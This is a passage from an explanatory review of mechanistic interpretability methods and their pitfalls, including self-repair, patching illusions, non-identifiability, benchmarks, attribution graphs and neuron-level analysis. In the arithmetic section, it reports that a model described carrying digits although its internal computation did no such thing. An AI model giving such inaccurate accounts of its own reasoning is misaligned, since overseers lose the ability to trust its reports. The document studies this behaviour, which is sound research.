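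*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the compensation by comparing a head's direct effect, which is what it adds to the right token's score by itself, with its total effect, which is how far the score falls when a researcher ablates the head. If a head adds 2 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, later components have made up 1.5. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, many of the later heads showed self-repair across a million tokens of text. The repair was imperfect, so ablating these heads still made a small but noticeable difference. Ablation therefore tends to understate the importance of such heads but doesn't hide it completely.

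Some self-repair happens because components that suppress the right answer suppress it less, rather than because backup components take over. In the indirect-object circuit, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to the two negative name movers. Once the name movers stop raising the right name's score, the negative name movers lower it less, and the score partly recovers.

Researchers can account for self-repair by reporting direct effects alongside ablations and by removing components in groups. It is hard to know which groups to try, because the number of possible groups doubles with each additional component.

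### Patching through a dormant pathway

Patching a direction in activation space, instead of a whole head, can create an effect that the model never produces by itself. Suppose neuron 1 has the value 1 when a sentence has some property and −1 when it does not, but nothing later in the model reads neuron 1. Neuron 2 does affect the output, but it stays at 0 on all normal inputs. A researcher now patches the direction in which both neurons rise together. The base sentence gives (−1, 0) and the source sentence gives (1, 0). The difference is (2, 0), and its component along the chosen direction is (1, 1), so the patched activation is

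(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch has carried information from a neuron that has no effect on the output into neuron 2, which is normally inactive. Neuron 2 is now active and the output changes, which wrongly suggests that the model stores the property along this direction and uses it.

Makelov and colleagues described such "interpretability illusions" in 2023. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux and colleagues, recounts the dispute that followed, in which Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search (DAS) by replying that an explanation found this way still lets a researcher predict and control what the model does. That is a fair answer if the aim is control, but it doesn't support a claim about how the model normally works, because in the example the model never uses neuron 2 for this property. A simple check is to patch the parts of the direction separately.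 Here, patching either neuron alone changes nothing, and a direction that works only as a mixture of two inactive parts is suspect.

### Circuits that change with the data

The scores used to decide which edges belong to a circuit can change with the sample of prompts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition for circuit-finding methods. One team noticed that the same edge could have a positive estimated effect in one sample from a task, suggesting that it helps the model find the right answer, and a negative effect in another, suggesting that it hinders the model. The team therefore recomputed each score on many random resamples of the data (bootstrapping) and discarded edges whose scores did not keep a stable sign.

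Attribution patching sometimes gives poor estimates whatever the sample. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* compares its predictions with the measured effects of ablating each of Pythia-70m's six layers and reports a correlation of 0.05. The correlation was negative in three of five much smaller transformers. Gradients are small and noisy at the end of training, so the slope at one point is a poor guide to the effect of a large change. Averaging the gradients along the whole path from the ablated value to the normal one raised the correlation for Pythia-70m to 0.98.

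That last figure shows only that the calculation works, as the paper points out, because with enough points on the path, the averaged gradient equals the ablation effect by a mathematical identity. In a harder test, the researcher used effects calculated in one of the small transformers to predict the effects in separately trained copies. After the researcher had aligned the copies as well as possible, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69.

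### Several explanations can fit perfectly

More data and better estimates would fix much of the above, but not non-identifiability, where the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The proposed circuit could be A alone, B alone, or both together. If a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit by setting it to 0, all three candidates reproduce the network exactly, so a faithfulness test can't distinguish them. Requiring the circuit to be minimal makes matters worse, because this rules out the true circuit, which contains both nodes, and gives no reason to prefer either of the other two.

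A different experiment separates the explanations. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1. The B-only explanation wrongly predicts 0, because A plays no part in it. Setting B to 1 rules out the A-only explanation in the same way. We can choose these experiments because we know where the two pathways are, but in a large model nobody knows in advance which interventions would tell the remaining explanations apart.

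Méloux and colleagues measured how common the problem is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. One way to calculate this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

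The researchers first ran every possible circuit in this network, which has six hidden neurons, on its own. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed every consistent way of reading its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR. They found 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 explanations of the network in total.

They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. They scored each possible placement of the steps by interchange intervention accuracy and found 159 with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. The interventions therefore ruled out some placements but did not determine which algorithm the network uses or where it is.

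As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit with one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

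These counts probably exaggerate the problem for any one claim about a language model. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so an explanation has few chances to be wrong, whereas an account of the indirect-object task has to work for thousands of sentences. The circuit count also used a permissive standard, since it did not require the circuits to predict the effects of interventions on the full network. But language models have far more components, and the problem got worse as the networks got larger. Méloux and colleagues reasonably argue that anyone who thinks it disappears in large models should show why.

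Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem of uniqueness either. Many circuits may tie for simplest, and it would be odd to reject a completely different account because it needs one extra neuron. An explanation that predicts and controls behaviour is enough for someone who wants to edit a model and finds that the rival explanations all lead to the same edit, but not for someone who wants to know how the model reached its answer, because the explanations differ on that point.

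### Causal abstraction can fit a random network

The placements in those small networks were at least restricted to groups of neurons. DAS has more freedom because it learns its own transformation of the activations, called the alignment map. This map was originally a rotation, which is linear. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map, and some evidence suggests that models store certain information non-linearly, so researchers might want to allow more flexible maps.

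In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that this freedom can make the test uninformative. If the map can be arbitrarily complex, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the same task, under fairly weak conditions. The most important condition is that different inputs always produce different activations, so that no information about the input is lost. Each layer must also have some activation that would lead to each possible output. A sufficiently complex map can then recover the input from the activation, calculate what the algorithm would do, and write back an activation that makes the network produce that answer, so the match hardly depends on the network's own computation.

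Such maps can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tried to map Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters onto an algorithm for the indirect-object task. The algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the two names appear. Using a small reversible neural network as the map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores at every stage, even before training.

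Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability. Restricting the test to linear maps therefore makes it much more informative, but it may miss whatever the model stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

Their theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The maps in the experiments did work on held-out examples, though, so testing on ordinary held-out data is not enough of a safeguard. A better safeguard is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the model. If the score is just as high there, it is not evidence of what the model learned.

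### Four kinds of error and a control for some of them

The dead salmon in the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* was real. In 2009 neuroscientists put one in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis then found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number that would respond by chance. The paper argues that interpretability has similar accidents, but that several different faults cause them:

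- **Estimation error:** the result would change with another random seed, dataset or setting, or it is a lucky hit among many tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model badly.
- **Non-identifiability:** incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **A mismatch between measurement and claim:** the researcher measured something other than what the conclusion is about.

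The distinction matters because a larger sample reduces estimation error but not the other three. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* contains a clear case of a mismatch. Researchers have concluded that two separately trained models learned the same features because the entries in their sparse autoencoders' dictionaries point in similar directions. In Pythia-70m the average similarity of the best matches was 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 is identical. Yet an autoencoder trained on one copy of the model reconstructed the other copy's activations worse than guessing their average would. Rotating the activations beforehand brought the reconstruction almost back to normal. The models did share much of their structure, but the similarity score did not measure whether a dictionary from one would work in the other.

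To guard against false discoveries, the *Dead Salmons* paper proposes applying the whole analysis to networks with the same architecture and random weights. These serve as the null hypothesis. If T is the score on the real network and the researcher builds B random ones, the estimated p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least T) / (B + 1)

If two of 100 random networks do as well as the real one, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. Other null models test narrower questions. Randomising one layer tests whether that layer matters, and comparing with a partly trained copy shows whether the structure appeared early or late in training. Researchers have used random-network controls for longer with linear probes, where they can change the conclusion considerably.

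The paper argues that many of the improvements in interpretability so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one method at a time. This is its answer to the possible objection that the field needs better methods more than it needs statistics. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to come up with hypotheses, and concedes that beating a random network is a low bar. Comparison with random networks would expose the overly flexible maps above, but it would not choose between two explanations that both fit a trained network and fail on random ones.

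*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how a result can pass one control and fail a stricter one. Language models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models rarely mentioned it when asked to explain their answers. Eftekharizadeh tested whether the computation behind the explanation still used the cue. In the strongest case, a direction identified the cue very well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect), and intervening on it shifted the model's predictions in the explanation more than intervening on a random direction with matching geometry did, in all three repetitions.

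Eftekharizadeh also ran a control that many studies would have omitted, fitting a direction in the same way after scrambling the labels, so that it could contain no information about which cue was which. This direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the apparent evidence came from the fitting procedure, not from the identity of the cue. A fourth model passed this stricter control on one measure, but the real and control interventions changed its activations by different amounts, so the comparison was not fair. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the evidence does not establish that the explanation uses the cue, but does not rule it out, because an untested pathway might still carry the cue.

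### An audit of unstated assumptions

A paper should state the assumptions under which its test supports a causal conclusion. For activation patching, two such assumptions are that the patch does not open a dormant pathway and that the chosen components account for all the routes to the output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten interpretability papers for such statements. None had a section devoted to the assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them at all. Five papers offered a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so with caveats. The other two, both about how the methods fail, separated them clearly.

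The audit is suggestive but weak, because Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person coded them. The standard was also strict. The audit doesn't credit the indirect-object paper with a test that could have proved it wrong, although Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that their circuit was incomplete and reported finding it. A second audit, with two coders and 30 papers, also found no dedicated sections, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details, where such a section is unlikely to appear. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers presented a validation score as causal support, depending on how the researchers resolved the coders' disagreements. The case for stating assumptions doesn't depend on these counts, because the dormant pathway and the overly flexible map show that a high score can mislead when an assumption fails.

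### Benchmarks and planted circuits

Methods are easier to compare when everyone uses the same models, prompts and scores, so Mueller and colleagues built a benchmark called MIB. Its four tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. One track is for finding circuits and the other is for finding variables.

In the circuit track, a method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards, so that a lucky choice of size cannot decide the result. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the edges, the two scores are

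CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits are from behaving like the model, so 0 is best.

The best method overall was a form of attribution patching that averages gradients between the original and altered inputs. Its circuits had distances between 0.00 and 0.04 on the indirect-object task and 0.22 on the harder science questions, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits on every task. All the scoring used replacement values from altered prompts, which favored methods that find circuits with the same kind of ablation.

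A low distance still doesn't show that a method found the right edges, because nobody knows which edges are right in an ordinary model. So Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to perform the indirect-object task with a circuit they had specified, and checked how well each method ranked that circuit's edges above the others. The table compares these results with the distances on two ordinary models. The last column gives the ranking results as an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

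| Method | Distance, GPT-2 small | Distance, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Planted edges (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, altered prompts | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Gradients averaged over inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Gradients averaged over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
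| Learned removal of edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

The overall winner, which averages gradients over inputs, was worse at finding the planted edges than plain attribution patching with average values, even though the latter produced much less faithful circuits in GPT-2 small. This is only one planted circuit, but it suggests that the method that best matches a model's behaviour may not be the best at finding its mechanism. The poor results of exact patching are also surprising, since the other patching methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because they could run it on fewer examples and because it tests each edge separately, when edges act together.

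Planted circuits have limits as test cases. Even when the program is known, as in the Tracr example, the "correct" set of edges can depend on which ablation is used. A model trained to follow a specified circuit may also be tidier internally than one that learned the same task from ordinary text.

The second track tests whether a method can find a given variable, scored on most tasks by interchange intervention accuracy. DAS was generally the best method, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. Success depended heavily on the variable. DAS reached 84% to 88% at the best layer for the position of the right answer in the science questions, but no method exceeded 66% for the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition. The low score could mean either that the methods failed to find this variable or that the models don't add the way schoolchildren do.

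Four teams entered ten methods in the 2025 competition, which used the same benchmark. One team combined the edge scores of several methods. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, its best combination had a performance ratio of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the strongest gradient-averaging method, and the same distance of 0.03. Another team discarded edges with unstable signs. By the distance measure, it did about as well as the earlier methods on most tasks, but much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B (0.45 compared with 0.14). Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the ranking depended on the score used and the teams had left many combinations of model and task untested.

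The largest gains were in finding variables. One team added non-linear steps to the training of DAS and raised its accuracy on facts about cities in Llama-3.1-8B. Average accuracy for a city's country, for example, rose from 58% to 70%. Accuracy on the carrying step did not improve. Arad and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues' result and warn that a map this flexible may have learned the variable instead of finding it in the model. They ask for further controls, and an obvious one would be to train the same map on a model with random weights.

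## What have circuit analyses established so far?

The most complete explanations are of very small networks that do one narrow task. In larger models, researchers have usually shown that a few intermediate steps exist and affect the output, while most of the surrounding computation remains unexplained.

### Two mechanisms in small networks

In arithmetic modulo 113, counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this kind of addition and worked out the algorithm it had learned. The network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles.

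For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents the inputs a and b by the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb. Its attention heads and MLP multiply these values and combine the products, as in the school formula

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching formula for the sine. The output layer then scores each candidate answer c by

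cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is right.

A single frequency would leave very little margin between the right answer and some wrong ones. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is about 0.01, compared with 2 for the right answer. The network used five frequencies, which gave the right answer a clear lead over all the others.

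The researchers found these sines and cosines in the network's weights and in the activity of its neurons, and the formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the output scores. Deleting the five frequencies from the output ruined performance, while deleting everything else slightly improved it. Few other circuits have passed a test this strict, in which the explanation covers the whole path from input to output and identifies which parts are noise. The explanation doesn't hold for every network that learns the task. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that transformers with a slightly different architecture can learn another circular method, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

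Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, occur in ordinary language models too. Suppose a story mentions "Zelda Quint" and later "Zelda" again, with each name a single token. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Quint" records that "Zelda" came before it. At the second "Zelda", the induction head attends to the position with that record and raises the score of "Quint" as the next token.

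In 2022, researchers at Anthropic proposed that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better by using earlier parts of the same text. The heads form during a short stretch of early training, at the same time as this ability abruptly improves. In small models, removing the heads also removed much of the ability, but for larger models the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened together. Other groups have since found induction heads in many models, including in the indirect-object circuit. Redwood Research's causal scrubbing test showed that the two-step account above is a simplification.

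### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Attention heads and MLPs are large components that do many different things, so a circuit made of them can't be very detailed. Single neurons are smaller, but many of them seemed to respond to unrelated inputs. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer to find better units. In its basic form, a sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f and then tries to rebuild x from them:

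f = g(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function g sets negative values to 0. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty that keeps the number of active features small. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds. After training, a person or another model names a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active.

A sparse autoencoder shows what an activation contains, but not how the next MLP uses it. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that a sparse autoencoder feature is typically spread over a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. Tracing one feature through an MLP would mean tracing all of those neurons. They instead used a transcoder, which has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder but takes the MLP's input and learns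 to predict its output. Its features can therefore stand in for the MLP's computation.

### How an attribution graph works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a_ℓ′ stands for the feature strengths at layer ℓ′, the prediction for the MLP output at layer ℓ is

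ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_ℓ′→ℓ a_ℓ′, summed over all ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

This keeps circuits short, because one feature can replace a chain of nearly identical features in successive layers. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features.

Swapping a model's MLPs for the transcoder gives a replacement model. In a research model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. That much disagreement makes it a poor guide to the original, even though the test cases were fairly hard. Ameisen and colleagues kept only those where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

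They therefore build a corrected version for each prompt. Wherever the transcoder's prediction is wrong, they add an "error node" that supplies the difference. They also fix the attention patterns (each head's weights over the tokens) at the values the original model computed. These corrections guarantee that the new version gives exactly the original's output, but it could still reach that output in a different way.

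With attention fixed, and a rescaling step fixed as well, features affect one another linearly. The influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the source's strength and w is the weight of the connection. The influences on a target add up to its total input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature has strength 2 and a connection of weight 0.3 to a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 0.6. Another feature contributes −0.2 and an error node contributes 0.5. The total is 0.9, and more than half of it comes from a source that nobody can interpret.

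The resulting attribution graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning usually removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. Researchers then group features with related meanings by hand and draw a simpler diagram. This diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by strengthening or suppressing the features in that model.

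### Capitals, rhymes and sums

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly answered Austin. It could have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or first identified the state as Texas. The graph contained both a direct route and a route through "Texas" features.

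Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by changing the features involved. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the "say a capital" features weakened but the "Texas" features hardly changed. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because general damage to the model would not produce the right capital of a different state.

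This is also the finding with the clearest outside replication. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the same question in Llama-3.1-8B using the model's own neurons instead of learned features. They picked out 23 of 257 influential neurons by hand, and these fell into six groups that matched those in Haiku. Changing the strength of five groups changed the answer as expected, but changing the sixth, for the general idea of a state, did not change the top answer. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

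The rhyming case concerns planning. After a first line that ended in "grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit. The same kind of intervention at other positions did not change the last word.

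They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. This tests whether the model can write towards a word represented at that point, but not whether it normally represents one there. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

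For 36 + 59, the graph split into two paths. One computed an approximate sum, near 92. The other computed the last digit, 5, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph contained no such procedure.

The 6-and-9 feature was also active in academic citations. In one citation, the journal's volume number was 36 and the year before its founding was 1959, so the publication year should end in 5. Replacing this feature with one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature adds last digits. This result fits the trouble Mueller and colleagues had locating a "carry the one" step, although they tested other models.

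### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They say that even in these cases the diagrams capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. The cases show that such mechanisms exist in the model, but not how often it uses them.

An attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't show why heads attend where they do. In a French prompt for the opposite of "small", the "opposite" features contributed to "large" by changing where some heads attended, which the graph could not represent. In July 2025, Anthropic published a way to trace attention.

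Some of the apparent confirmation is also guaranteed by the method. The interventions hold earlier layers at chosen values, so direct effects on features in those layers agree with the graph whatever the original model does. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also warn that failing to find anything dangerous in a model would be only slight evidence of safety, because their method could easily have missed the relevant computation.

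### Harmful intent and wrong answers

Learned features have also helped researchers choose between rival explanations. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce. The model was therefore not reliably choosing the wrong option.

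On ordinary questions, certain attention heads find the right option and pass its letter forward. A head computes a query at the position that needs information and a key at each position that might supply it, and it attends most where query and key match best. In these heads, a feature for "a multiple-choice answer is needed" contributes to the query and a "correct answer" feature contributes to the key. Goel and colleagues considered three ways in which a harmful context could interfere:

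1. The model no longer registers which option is correct.
2. The heads still select the correct option, but a later component reverses the choice.
3. Something prevents the heads from attending to the correct option.

They tested the first explanation by measuring the "correct answer" feature. It was weaker than usual, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the incorrect one. The second explanation requires the heads to keep attending more to the correct option. Instead, the heads attended similarly to both options, often slightly more to the incorrect one, so the error had already happened by this stage.

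That left the third possibility. Suppressing a "refuse and redirect" feature, which is usually active when the model detects a harmful request and offers an alternative, brought accuracy back up to 93%. This result alone would not rule out a late reversal, because a refusal feature that acted late could have the same effect. But suppressing the feature only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads worked equally well, which places the interference in those heads.

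Goel and colleagues computed how strongly pairs of features raise or lower attention in one of these heads, and compared the results with 1,000 random pairs. The refusal feature's interaction with a feature for harmful content was 3.4 standard deviations below the average. It had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature, although one might expect it to work against that feature. Apparently the heads attend less to text that looks harmful, which sometimes draws their attention away from the correct option.

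If so, suppressing the harm feature on the correct option should also restore accuracy, but it did not do so consistently. Strengthening the harm feature on the *incorrect* option raised accuracy to 81%, but only when the researchers intervened in more layers and earlier ones. Goel and colleagues suggest that several features may detect harm together. They also found that unexplained error components interact with the refusal feature. The evidence is good for where the interference happens and for the refusal feature's part in it, but the harm feature's part is uncertain. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the study like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

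Before the training that turns it into an assistant, the base model answered every question correctly even with the harmful statement. The later training may have created the mechanism or applied an existing one to new situations.

### Doubts about learned features

All of these results depend on features learned by a second network, which could produce convincing features even if the model being studied had learned nothing. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and standard automated tests rated many of the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network still passes on information about its input, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to a particular word. A readable label therefore doesn't prove that the model learned the feature or uses it. The interventions on "Texas" and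 "rabbit" are much better evidence, because they changed what the model wrote in a specific way.

Learned features also don't capture everything in a model's activations. In a forum comment (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*), Bushnaq (2024) estimated that passing a single layer through one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time made a model predict about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit means inserting autoencoders at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse. Error nodes restore the model's original output, but only by adding back the part of the activations that the features don't explain.

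### Models trained to have few connections

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to understand. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described small transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights held at zero. With so few connections, the circuit for a simple task can be small enough to draw. In the circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, for instance, one neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred and another registers whether it was single or double. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and the second's to copy its type.

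The sparser models were easier to interpret but worse at predicting text, though larger ones were better at combining interpretability with accurate prediction. According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), a study by Anthropic researchers in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an outside replication of the OpenAI setup by Drori also found small, interpretable circuits, but some were unfaithful to the model's actual computation.

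### Connections that do nothing useful

An attribution graph explains how a model processes one prompt. Reading the model's connections once and knowing what they do on every input would be far more useful, but many of the connections may be accidental. Under the superposition hypothesis, features overlap slightly in the residual stream, so each one partly picks up what the others write there. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls the resulting connections interference weights and describes them as a central obstacle to general circuit analysis. Researchers studied one prompt at a time mainly to avoid these weights.

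The 2026 study found such weights in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. The model can predict the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make predictions worse. Other paths normally outweigh it.

To look for more cases, the researchers calculated the direct connections between all the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million of them. They scored connections by effectiveness, which is how much a connection changes the model's output probabilities, and by helpfulness, which is how much the prediction error rises when they remove it. Harmful connections have negative helpfulness. A connection's size was a poor guide to either score. Nearly all of the most effective connections were helpful, but helpful and harmful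 ones were mixed together in the middle range of effectiveness.

Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the prediction error by only 0.01 nats (the error was about 3.3 nats at the end of training), but left about 100 million connections. Nearly half of the connections in a random sample were helpful on average. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would still take about 8 million connections, more than the original model has parameters. The researchers conclude that deleting bad connections won't make even this tiny model understandable, and that they need better units to describe it.

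### The return to single neurons

Some researchers now think that neurons, which the field had largely given up on, may be the best units for circuit analysis. Arora and colleagues, mostly at the research lab Transluce, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the MLP's output, which mixes the contributions of all the neurons, instead of each neuron's activity. On a test of subject-verb agreement, using neuron activity made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better attribution method as well, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Neurons also leave no error term, because they are the model's own parts.

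The connections between neurons are less manageable. In a test that removed connections instead of neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to recover just over 80% of the behaviour. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped start research on circuits. In 2023, by contrast, Bricken and colleagues scored the median neuron in their one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

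Cammarata's explanation is that a neuron starts with a simple job, which then expands. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron's jobs were unrelated. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on how you treat weak activity and what you count as one job.

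Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with experiments on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides most of its MLP neurons among "experts" and uses only a few experts for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. The team also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, the team replaced a neuron's strong activity with values predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

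*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a separate project at Anthropic, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. For example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes "John" for two inputs that have little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented something related to it. Part 2 reports that neurons steer behaviour about as well as trained methods do.

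So three groups, using different methods, have found that neurons are more usable than researchers had believed. These findings don't remove the interference weights, which arise in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, similarly argues that features are packed together in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

It is less clear that large models are becoming simpler. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, applied a version of the pruning test to 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A person explaining one prediction has to deal with that many neurons, and labeling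 each one clearly would not by itself explain how they work together.

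## What does a linear probe show, and how can it be checked?

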